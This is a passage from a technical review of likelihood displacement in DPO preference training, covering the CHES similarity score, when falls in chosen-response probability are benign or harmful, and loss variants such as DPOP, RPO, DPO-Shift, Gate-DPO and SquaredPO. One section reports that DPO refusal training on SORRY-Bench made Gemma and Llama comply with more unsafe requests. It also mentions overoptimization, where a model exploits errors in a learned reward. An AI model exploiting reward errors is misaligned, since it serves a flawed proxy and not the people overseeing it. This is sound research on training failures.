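Razin and colleagues also recorded which tokens gained probability in the single-prompt experiments, which had ruled out long responses and competing examples as necessary causes of the drop. The prompts contained statements about whether ends justify means. The fourth column of the table lists the tokens that had gained probability when measured after 5, 25 or 100 steps, excluding spelling variants of the chosen answer.

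| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Other answers that gained | Mean gain of the chosen token after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None | 0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | 0.02 or less |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah | 0.84 |
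| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None | 0.02 or less |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, Perhaps, No, Never | 0.86 |

The falls look dramatic partly because each is the largest drop between any two steps, not the change from start to finish. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" first rose by 0.53 on average within five steps and fell later. In four of the six settings, the chosen token ended above its starting probability, so those runs as a whole don't meet the paper's definition of likelihood displacement.

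The answers that gained probability fit the theory fairly well. When the chosen and rejected answers were opposites, the probability went mostly to variants of the chosen one. In Llama-3-8B, it moved from "Yes" to "yes", with and without a leading space. These are separate tokens with the same meaning, so the model's answer hardly changed. Answers with a different meaning gained probability mainly when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

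But the best-known result, that preferring "No" to "Never" raises the probability of "Yes", comes from early in training. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained 0.40 in probability on average in the first five steps. By step 25, " no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and by step 100 " no" and " No" together had gained 0.84. In the other two models, each opposite-answer token gained probability in only one or two runs. Stopping training at the wrong moment could still produce a model that gives the opposite answer.

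The size of the drops also varied with the method. With IPO, the chosen token's probability never dropped by more than 0.04 in three of the six settings, although the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B still fell from 0.88 to 0.01. Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for IPO because higher rates made training unstable, so the smaller drops may not be due to the IPO loss itself.

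### From single tokens to the CHES score

A longer response has one hidden vector for each token the model predicts, but the model uses the same output vectors at every position. In the one-token case, training the output vectors always helped raise the chosen token's probability. It can now lower that probability, because an update that makes "dollars" less likely after "15" changes the output vector for "dollars", which the model also uses after "12".

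Razin and colleagues show that the change in the chosen response's log probability then depends on inner products between hidden vectors. Some compare a position in the chosen response with a position in the rejected one, and others compare two positions in the chosen response. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's prediction errors at the two positions. For example, the coefficient can't be negative if the correct next token is the same at both positions. When the coefficient is positive, similarity between the two responses lowers the chosen response's log probability, and similarity within the chosen response raises it.

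Computing all the coefficients would be cumbersome. Across three models and two datasets, an average of more than 69% of them were positive, so Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

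CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If H⁻ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4.

The CHES formula has the same form as the gradient condition, under which the chosen response's probability falls if g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖² is positive. CHES replaces each gradient with a sum of hidden vectors. This takes much less compute, since one forward pass over the dataset is enough to score every pair, but it discards the information about prediction errors that the gradients contain.

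### Testing the score on preference data

To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings by language models, and ranked them by CHES score. They formed five subsets of 512 pairs each, taken from the bottom and top of the ranking and from around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO and measured the change in the average log probability of that subset's chosen responses.

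The results followed the same order as the scores in every model. The log probability of chosen responses fell sharply in the highest-scoring subset and rose in the lowest-scoring one. The same pattern held on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human judgments, and with IPO.

Two other measures of similarity, length-normalized edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden vectors, failed the same test. For almost all the subsets selected with these measures, the chosen responses became more likely, and the few decreases were small. Shared text can therefore cause displacement in controlled settings without being a useful predictor of it in a mixed dataset. Two paraphrases may have few words in common but similar hidden vectors, while changing one word can reverse an answer's meaning.

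The experiment is a good test of the score's practical value, but it leaves open whether similarity or length does the work. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors of different responses in Llama-3-8B were positive on UltraFeedback. As a rough approximation, suppose they all equal some positive number a, including those within a response. With n₊ tokens in the chosen response and n₋ in the rejected one, the score becomes

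a × n₊ × (n₋ − n₊),

which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. A chosen response of 100 tokens against a rejected one of 200 scores 10,000a, and the opposite case scores −20,000a. Razin and colleagues did find that rejected responses were often the longer ones in high-scoring pairs and chosen responses in low-scoring pairs. Neither of the alternatives they tested was the difference in length, so that difference might explain part of the ranking. It might also be a real cause, because a longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient.

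A length-normalized version divides H⁺·H⁻ by n₊ × n₋ and ‖H⁺‖² by n₊². Every pair would score zero under the approximation above, so any differences in score come from the hidden vectors and not the token counts. Razin and colleagues used this version to filter a dataset of refusals.

The runs were also short, since one pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32 takes only 16 updates. That suits a theory about the immediate change in probability, but the single-prompt runs showed that a lot can change between steps 5 and 100. The theory also gives no simple rule for which whole responses gain probability, because the signs of the coefficients are hard to predict for a response outside the pair.

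### Similarity across pairs and other later evidence

Interference can also come from other pairs in the dataset, because they change the same output vectors. Razin and colleagues extend the one-token theory to many prompts and find that a pair from another prompt can lower the chosen token's probability even if the two pairs share no tokens. Suppose one prompt prefers "No" to "Never" and another prefers "Sure" to "Maybe". If the prompts have similar hidden vectors, training on the second also makes "Sure" more likely and "Maybe" less likely on the first. This lowers the probability of "No" on the first prompt if "Sure" was already more likely than "Maybe" there.

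Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found evidence of such interference in longer responses. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response and another similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the probabilities of most others barely changed. After one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to correlations in meaning, which cause an update for one response to affect others.

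Kim and colleagues' single-pair result comes from one training step. In the single-prompt experiments, the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B rose over the first few steps before it fell, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that interference between pairs can lower the probability of chosen responses immediately, while a single pair may need several updates to do so.

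Later papers often cite the similarity explanation but measure something else. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on pairs to which the reference model gives similar likelihoods, and treats these pairs as a source of displacement. But two responses can have equal likelihoods and opposite content, as when a model gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.4 each.

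Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, sorted UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the rating gap, the lower the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Training loss also fell more slowly and the margins stayed smaller. Pang and colleagues suggest displacement between similar responses as a possible reason, but responses with close ratings aren't necessarily similar, since two essays with little in common can receive the same rating. Close ratings may also mean less reliable labels, which would hurt DPO even if no chosen response lost probability.

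## When the fall in probability helps and when it harms

When a chosen response becomes less likely, other responses gain the probability it loses, so the effect depends on how good those responses are. Razin and colleagues call the fall benign if the responses that gain are as preferable as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. In their single-token experiments, probability shifting from "Yes" to "yes" is benign, while probability shifting from "No" to "Yes" is catastrophic.

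This test is a little too strict if the aim is a higher average reward. Rejected responses lose probability too, and moving probability from a bad response to a mediocre one is an improvement. The average reward on a prompt rises whenever the responses that gain probability are better on average than those that lose it, with each response weighted by the size of its change. So the average reward can rise even when the responses that gain are somewhat worse than the chosen one.

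### A case where the chosen response should lose

Song and colleagues give an example in which training ought to lower the chosen response's probability. A model can give three responses, A, B and C, each described by two numbers called features. A response's score is the inner product of its features and the model's two weights, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The weights start at (1, 1), which gives every response a score of 1. The data compare only A and B, and judges prefer B.

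| Response | Features | Probability at weights (1, 1) | Probability at weights (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | (1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.090 |
| B (chosen) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.333 | 0.245 |
| C (never compared) | (0, 1) | 0.333 | 0.665 |

DPO moves the weights in the direction of B's features minus A's, (−1/2, 1/2), so the first weight falls and the second rises by the same amount. When the weights reach (0, 2), the scores of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. B is then 2.7 times as likely as A and the loss has fallen, but both A and B have lost probability to C.

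B's features lie halfway between those of A and C, so its score stays at 1 while A's falls and C's rises by the same amount. The exponential of C's score grows by more than the exponential of A's shrinks, so B's probability must fall further with every step.

Whether this is the right result depends on C's reward. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of the two features, the comparison between A and B determines C's relative reward. C's features are twice B's minus A's, so its reward must be twice B's reward minus A's. With rewards of 1 for A and 5.5 for B, C's reward is 10. (The paper prints the reward weights as (10, 1), which would make C the worst response, but its argument works only with (1, 10).) At β = 4.5, the probabilities in the last column are exactly the RLHF optimum for these rewards, so RLHF would lower B's probability just as much.

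DPO makes the same update whatever C's true reward is, because C never appears in the data. Suppose the features track length, and A is a short answer, B a medium one and C an extremely long one. Judges who prefer the medium answer to the short one may still dislike the long one. The update raises the average reward from 5.5 to 8.1 if C's reward is 10, but lowers it from 2.2 to 1.4 if C's reward is 0. It leaves the average unchanged when C's reward is about 2.2, well below the chosen response's reward of 5.5.

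This kind of extrapolation works only if the features that the model uses to generalize also determine quality. The comparisons must also vary enough to show how the reward depends on each feature, which is a form of coverage.

Song and colleagues tested a larger version with 100 responses, 16 features and a reward that was again a weighted sum of the features. All 10,000 comparisons used only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and online reinforcement learning with a learned reward model both made the preferred responses less likely and the unseen best response more likely.

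They then removed the features, so a comparison gave no information about any third response. They assigned random rewards to 500 responses and used only half of them in the comparisons. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although many of those responses were bad. This rise probably depends on details of the optimizer or the model's set-up, because when each response has its own score, plain gradient descent changes the two scores in a comparison by equal and opposite amounts. If all responses start with equal probability, it therefore cannot push the combined probability of the compared responses below its starting value. Without shared features, the data also could not direct probability to the good unseen responses.

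Kim and colleagues describe another reason for a harmless fall. They prove that, if updates to one response don't affect others, a DPO step lowers a response's probability when the model's implied win rate for it is higher than its win rate in the data. For example, a response might win 6 of its 10 comparisons while the model's margins imply 8 wins. DPO then lowers the response's probability to correct the overestimate, even though the response usually wins. This explanation applies only when responses are compared repeatedly, because a chosen response with only one label has a recorded win rate of 100%, which the model cannot exceed.

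### Refusal training that produced compliance

Razin and colleagues found a harmful case in safety training. They tried to use DPO to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled them as refusals or non-refusals. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen one. If both had the same label, a reward model picked between them.

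After training on 85% of the prompts, Llama refused 33.4% of those prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusal rates on the remaining prompts dropped by similar amounts. The training had no helpfulness objective, so the common trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Such a pair shows which refusal the reward model scored higher, but not whether the model should refuse. DPO still lowers the probability of the rejected refusal, and the probability of the preferred one can fall with it, as "No" did when the rejected answer was "Never". Picking the winner at random in tied pairs gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the main problem.

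The model in training generated all the responses, so on-policy data alone doesn't prevent harmful displacement. Such data may have contributed here, because a model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals for a prompt. Razin and colleagues point out that iterative DPO can create the same situation, since each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have improved.

One result fits this explanation less well. Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals. In both cases, refusal rates and the probabilities of the chosen responses fell. If similar pairs moved probability to the opposite kind of answer, training on pairs of non-refusals should have increased refusals. Perhaps the probability moved to other non-refusals instead, and the change spread to prompts the models used to refuse.

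### Filtering, an SFT term and human-labeled pairs

Razin and colleagues tested three remedies. The first was to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which measure how similar the hidden vectors of the two responses are. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again.

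Discarding 95% of the data may also reduce the amount of training, which would limit any damage. But less training alone would leave the refusal rate near its starting point, so the increase must come from the pairs that remained. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two responses of the same type, so the filter tended to keep pairs whose labels carried information about refusing. A comparison with a filter that keeps only the mixed pairs would show how much the hidden vectors add to the labels.

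The second remedy kept all the pairs and added an SFT term for the chosen responses to the loss. This prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. That makes sense for this dataset, because the SFT term can keep the probability of a chosen refusal from falling but can't make a comparison between two refusals informative. When neither response is a refusal, the term also reinforces an unsafe answer.

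The third was to train on SORRY-Bench's collection of responses, which came from a variety of base and safety-trained models and were labeled by human raters. With these pairs, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates did not drop. Both the responses and the labels came from different sources than in the original dataset, so the result doesn't show that human labels made the difference, since more varied responses might have been enough.

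For refusal training, the results suggest that choosing better pairs works better than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering would also improve general instruction following. Discarding most of a chat dataset could do more harm than good, especially if the displacement there is harmless.

### Chosen probability and chat quality

In ordinary chat, the probability of one particular response is a weak guide to what the model will write. A 300-token response might have a log probability of −300 before training and −320 afterwards, but the model would almost never produce that exact text in either case. A prompt also has a vast number of good answers, so probability lost by one can easily go to other good answers.

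Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at instruction following that displacement may often be benign there. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a model can improve overall even as some probability shifts to worse responses, and it might have improved more without that shift.

Benchmark scores don't give a simple answer either. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback and tested it before and after:

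| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length (%) | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| MT-Bench, conversations of two turns (score out of 10) | 8.10 | 7.75 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors (%) | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| GSM8K, school math problems (%) | 74.9 | 73.6 |

DPO improved the model's chat on only one of two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, although language models grade both. No single number, including the probability of the chosen responses, could predict both results. The drop on GSM8K is about 17 of 1,319 problems, which could be due to chance.

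The value of preserving the probability of a chosen response likely also depends on how good the response is. A chosen response was only preferred to one other response, and the model may be able to write a better one. Kim and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from their reference model, as scored by a reward model. A model trained with DPO on the new pairs won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs, a small advantage in the expected direction.

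### What lowering rejected responses contributes

The push against rejected responses can drag chosen ones down, which raises the question of whether training would be better without it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what this push contributes during training. The researchers split the DPO gradient into a part that raises chosen responses and a part that lowers rejected ones. They collected the finished model's responses to held-out prompts and checked, at several points in training, whether each part moved the model towards those responses. They measured this with the inner product of two gradients, which is positive if a small step makes the final responses more likely.

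When Pythia-2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on prompts like those in training, raising the probability of chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final responses. Lowering the probability of rejected responses had no clear effect on that movement. On prompts from another dataset of requests for help, raising chosen responses early in training moved the model towards its final responses, while lowering rejected ones moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change.

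A step towards the final responses isn't necessarily an improvement, because those responses could be bad. So Wang and colleagues also removed each part during the phase when it opposed the final responses, and win rates fell both times. The push against rejected responses therefore seems useful even early on, perhaps because it keeps the model from copying the chosen responses too closely.

They also tested a schedule that gradually shifts the weight of the loss from raising chosen responses to lowering rejected ones. It achieved higher AlpacaEval win rates than standard DPO on Pythia, Qwen and Llama3-8B. This result is hard to reconcile with the removal test, because the schedule also puts less weight on lowering rejected responses at the start. But it suggests that chat can improve even when the loss puts very little weight on raising chosen responses by the end of training.

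Lowering the probability of responses had a different effect in PPO and GRPO, where it worked against the final responses throughout training and roughly canceled the upward push. Wang and colleagues think this keeps the model exploring alternatives. Online training can score those alternatives, but offline DPO cannot check whether the responses that gain probability are good.

### Tasks with few correct answers

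The probability of a correct answer matters more when few answers are correct. If a model must choose one of five labels, any probability that the correct label loses goes to a wrong label or to invalid output. Mathematics lies between this kind of classification and chat, because a problem may have one correct result but many valid solutions. A particular worked solution can become less likely without harm if other valid solutions gain the probability it loses.

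Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured both accuracy and the probability of correct answers on three tasks about financial filings. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 synthetic pairs, using a version of DPO that averages log probabilities over tokens and adds an SFT term. About two thirds of the pairs preferred a long, detailed analysis to a shortened version without its figures and dates. The rest preferred a call to the correct software tool over a call to the wrong one. The results are averages over eight training runs:

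| Task | Accuracy before DPO (%) | Accuracy after DPO (%) | Change in correct answer's log probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −1.04 |
| Choose one of five labels for a query | 93.75 | 63.59 | −1.47 |

The tasks that lost more log probability also lost more accuracy, but the two losses weren't proportional. The correct tool call lost almost as much log probability as the correct label, but accuracy fell only about a ninth as much. One reason is that the model always wrote the most likely next token in these tests, so a correct token could lose much of its probability and still be chosen if it remained more likely than every alternative.

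Part of the mismatch may arise because Yuan tested accuracy with the model's weights rounded to four bits but took the log probabilities in the table from a model with unrounded base weights. With rounded weights, the log probabilities changed by −0.008, −0.22 and −1.59 from step 20 to the end of training, much closer in proportion to the accuracy losses. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ, but the probability of the correct answer may predict accuracy better than the table suggests.

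The extraction task also produced a clear case of benign displacement, in which the expected text lost probability to another way of writing the same answer. Partway through training, accuracy was 62% under strict text matching. Most of the apparent errors were differences in form, such as "1" in place of "Item 1", and accuracy was 99% when the scoring accepted these variants.

That justification does not apply to the label task. At the worst point, about 20% of the outputs were labels the model had invented, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". The model later invented fewer labels but more often chose valid labels that were wrong for the query. Final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across the eight runs.

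These losses occurred even though the chosen responses in the training data stayed about as likely as before. Their average log probability per token changed by only 0.05, while that of the rejected responses fell by 14.2. Lowering the probability of rejected responses accounted for more than 96% of the margin. A model can therefore lose other abilities even when the probability of the chosen responses in its training pairs is stable.

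The experiment doesn't identify what caused the damage, because it had no run without the SFT term, and the SFT gradient, the upward push and the downward push all change the same weights. A lack of training pairs can't be the whole explanation, because neither extraction nor labeling had any, and extraction still worked. Yuan suggests that the preference for long, detailed answers interfered most with the task that required a bare label, but three tasks on one small model are too few to test this. Someone monitoring only the chosen training responses would have missed a 30-point loss of accuracy, but the probability of correct answers on the labeling task fell along with accuracy.

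## Changes to the loss that keep the chosen response likely

Yuan's model lost 30 points of accuracy on the labeling task even though its loss included a term meant to keep the chosen responses likely. That term is one of several proposed changes to the DPO loss. Some do more to raise the probability of the chosen response, some do less to lower the probability of the rejected one, and some replace the KL divergence used to derive the loss.

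This comparison uses a for the chosen response's log ratio, log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)), and b for the rejected response's. A negative value means the response has become less likely. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(a − b)), and its gradient pushes a up and b down with equal weight.

### Anchoring the chosen response

Pal and colleagues' DPOP loss subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

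L = −log σ(β(a − b − λ max(0, −a))).

When a is positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When a is negative, the expression inside the outer brackets equals (1 + λ)a − b, so the gradient weights raising the chosen response's log-probability 1 + λ times as heavily as lowering the rejected response's. In the earlier example with gradients g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), DPO lowers the chosen response's probability, but when the penalty is active, any λ above 1 raises it.

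Another anchor adds the SFT loss on the chosen response:

L = −log σ(β(a − b)) − α log π(y⁺ | x).

Liu and colleagues call this Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), and a group led by Richard Pang used a closely related loss in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). Many implementations divide the added log probability by the number of tokens. The added term raises the weight on the upward push to βσ(−margin) + α, while the weight on the downward push stays at βσ(−margin). As the margin grows, both DPO weights shrink but α stays the same, so late training is mostly SFT on the chosen responses.

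In the running example, one model raises the probability of the chosen response from 0.30 to 0.45, and the other lowers it to 0.15. DPO gives both models the same score, but with either anchor their scores differ.

| Loss at β = 1 | Reference | Chosen response gains | Chosen response loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.095 | 1.435 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 0.5 | 1.295 | 0.495 | 1.044 |

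With DPOP, halving the chosen response's probability now gives a higher loss than not training. With the likelihood term at α = 0.5, halving gives a higher loss than raising the probability but still a lower loss than the reference model, so this setting would not rule out halving. At α = 1, halving gives a slightly higher loss than the reference, 1.99 against 1.90.

Neither anchor sets a minimum probability for the chosen response. A model that halves the chosen response's probability can still reach a DPOP loss of 0.095 if it makes the rejected response 640 times less likely, compared with 20 times for the same loss under DPO. The penalty discourages displacement, but whether displacement still happens depends on how the two gradients interact.

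### Why a likelihood term can protect against overoptimization

Liu and colleagues derived their term from a different problem, overoptimization, in which a model exploits errors in a learned reward function, usually on responses with little data. A cautious learner could instead choose the policy that does best under the least favorable reward function that still fits the comparisons.

Let L(r) be the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function r, and let π_base be some baseline distribution of responses. The cautious policy maximizes, over π, the minimum over r of

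η(E_π r(x, y) − E_base r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r).

The reward function that attains the minimum fits the judgments reasonably well but gives the policy's responses low rewards compared with the baseline's. The constant η sets the weight of this pessimism.

If the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the maximization for a fixed r is the RLHF problem from the derivation of DPO. Its optimal value is β log Z(x), which leaves β log Z(x) − E_base r(x, y) in the brackets. Substituting r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x) cancels Z once more, and the result is

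−β E_base log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The reference model is fixed, so minimizing this means raising the probability of the baseline responses. L(r) becomes the DPO loss. If the chosen responses serve as the baseline, the objective is DPO plus an SFT term with α = ηβ. On this account, the SFT term keeps the model near responses covered by the data, and the stable probability of the chosen responses is a by-product.

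The term adds little computation because DPO already computes the log probability it uses. But it adds a constant to tune, and it trains the model to imitate the chosen response even when the model could write a better one. It also doesn't limit how far the probability of the rejected response can fall, and that fall accounted for nearly all of the margin in Yuan's runs.

Cal-DPO, a 2024 method by Xiao and colleagues, adds (a − c)² + (b + c)² to the DPO loss, where c = 1/(2β). These terms pull a toward c and b toward −c, so the loss constrains the level of both log ratios as well as the gap between them.

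Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, applies the SFT loss to only some pairs. It first trains with DPO on pairs whose two responses have a larger difference in ratings, then switches to SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs. This removes DPO's downward push on response probabilities where the ratings are nearly tied. On UltraFeedback, a rating-difference threshold of 0.5 put 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs in the SFT stage.

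### Weakening the push on the rejected response

DPO-Shift, MaPPO and Gate-DPO all use a loss of the form

−log σ(β(a − k b)),

with a coefficient k between 0 and 1 on the rejected response's log ratio. Setting k = 1 gives DPO. Apart from a positive factor, a small step on one pair changes the two log probabilities by

chosen: ‖g⁺‖² − k g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − k‖g⁻‖².

Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) for the chosen response and (2, 1) for the rejected one. At k = 0.45, the changes are +0.1 for the chosen response and −0.25 for the rejected one, as intended. At k = 0.3, they are +0.4 and +0.5, so both responses become more likely, but the rejected one gains more, contrary to the preference.

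An equal drop in a and b now raises the loss, because a drop of d in both lowers a − k b by (1 − k)d. This increase is small when k is close to 1. In the running example, k = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.114 when the chosen response becomes more likely and 0.127 when it becomes less likely. With k = 0.5, the losses are 0.230 and 0.370.

When the two rewards have unequal weights, Z(x) no longer cancels, and these losses leave out the remaining term, (1 − k)β log Z(x). Fitting the preferences perfectly therefore no longer leads to the RLHF optimum.

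In DPO-Shift, k is the same for every pair and is either fixed or changes linearly during training. Yang and colleagues prove that a step with k below 1 changes the chosen log probability, relative to a DPO step, by an amount proportional to (1 − k) g⁺·g⁻, so it raises that probability only if the inner product g⁺·g⁻ is positive. On the UltraFeedback test set, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs under an SFT version of Llama 3-8B. Setting k below 1 also made the margin grow more slowly for 81.7% of pairs.

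They also tried k = 1.05, which strengthens the downward push slightly. The model soon produced unreadable text.

*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets k for each pair to the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores, which lie on a scale of length one. The loss is therefore nearly the full DPO loss when the chosen response scores much higher, and it barely pushes the rejected response down when the scores are close. The name stands for maximum a posteriori preference optimization, because the derivation adds a prior over rewards to DPO's maximum-likelihood objective. The paper uses a prior that reduces to the coefficient k but notes that other priors would also be acceptable, so the derivation doesn't single out this formula.

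One of their pairs has two correct solutions to a problem about a printer, with scores of 0.95 and 0.91, so k is only 0.04. The log probabilities were:

| Model | Chosen solution | Rejected solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 |
| DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 |
| MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 |

MaPPO kept the chosen solution likely, but the probability of the rejected solution, which is also correct, still fell enormously. With k = 0.04, training on this pair alone does little to lower that probability, so most of the drop probably came from training on other pairs. MaPPO also needs a reward model to score every response, a component DPO was designed to avoid.

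### Reducing the push once the rejected response is unlikely

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, make k depend on the current probability of the rejected response. They aim to limit the squeezing effect, since pushing down a response that is already very unlikely brings little benefit. Their method, Gate-DPO, uses

k = σ(50(s − τ)),

where s measures how likely the model finds the rejected response's tokens and τ is a threshold. One version takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.10. There k is 0.99 when the mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and never less than 0.007. The other version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.005. Its k never drops below 0.44, so it can only roughly halve the downward push. Training treats k as a constant when it computes the gradient.

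The gate also indirectly strengthens the upward push on the chosen response. In DPO, a steep fall in the rejected response's probability makes the margin large, which shrinks the weight σ(−margin) on both pushes. Gate-DPO counts only part of that fall toward the margin, so the upward push stays substantial for longer.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives average changes in log probability from the SFT model. The gap is the change for the chosen response minus the change for the rejected response.

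| Method | Gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, mean probability | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

IPO and one version of Gate-DPO produced the same gap between chosen and rejected responses, but the chosen responses became less likely under IPO and more likely under Gate-DPO. Cal-DPO did nearly as well as Gate-DPO, so anchoring both responses may be enough without a gate. Extra SFT on both responses before DPO did not help the chosen ones, which lost 12.20.

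DPO-Shift did much worse here than in Yang and colleagues' own experiments. Its results depend heavily on k, and a coefficient close to 1 leaves most of the downward push in place.

Gate-DPO raised the probability of chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But plain DPO didn't always lower it. On LLaMA-7B, the change under plain DPO was −0.06 with Anthropic-HH and +1.13 with UltraFeedback, so Gate-DPO had little decline to correct.

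### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty in the RLHF objective and derive a new loss from it. They use f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y | x) f(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

where the sum runs over all responses and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL. Let t⁺ and t⁻ be the probability ratios π/π_ref of the chosen and rejected responses. The same steps that lead to DPO now give the loss

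−log σ(βf′(t⁺) − βf′(t⁻)).

The paper sets two conditions on f. The first is that f′(t) tends to −∞ as t falls to zero. If f is continuous on t ≥ 0 and continuously differentiable on t > 0, and f′(t) has a limit, possibly infinite, as t falls to zero, then the derivation works exactly when this condition holds. The condition guarantees that the optimum gives every response nonzero probability, so the reward difference can be calculated from the probabilities. Earlier work required f to be convex, but the derivation doesn't need this.

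Pipano and colleagues call f displacement-resistant if the value of t at which it is smallest is at least 1:

argmin f(t) ≥ 1, over t ≥ 0.

The reason comes from the truncated objective discussed earlier, whose penalty covers only responses in the dataset. Suppose f has a unique minimum at some c no greater than 1, and an unseen response has a reward at least as high as that of any compared response. Then, at the optimum, no compared response has more than c times its reference probability. For t log t, c is 1/e, which gives the 37% ceiling found earlier. When c = 1, the ceiling no longer forces compared responses to lose probability, but they still can. The paper therefore presents the condition as necessary for preventing displacement and does not claim that it is sufficient.

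Another problem is that the condition depends on how one writes f. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f leaves the full divergence unchanged, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. It also leaves the loss unchanged, because it adds the same constant to f′(t⁺) and f′(t⁻). Reverse KL can therefore use f(t) = t log t − t + 1, which is smallest at t = 1 and gives exactly the DPO loss. Plain DPO also comes from a displacement-resistant f, so the condition can't by itself explain why one loss displaces less than another.

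The new loss still matches the optimum of an RLHF objective, but with D_f as the penalty, and this optimum generally differs from the one under reverse KL. Pipano and colleagues also prove that, under the truncated objective, every f for which the derivation works gives the same loss. Changing the divergence therefore does not make training on pairs enforce the penalty on responses outside the dataset.

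### SquaredPO

The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses the nonconvex function f(t) = (log t)²/2, so f′(t) = (log t)/t. This is DPO with β divided by each response's probability ratio t. Pipano and colleagues argue that this protects the chosen response, because its effective β grows as it becomes less likely, which counteracts the fall.

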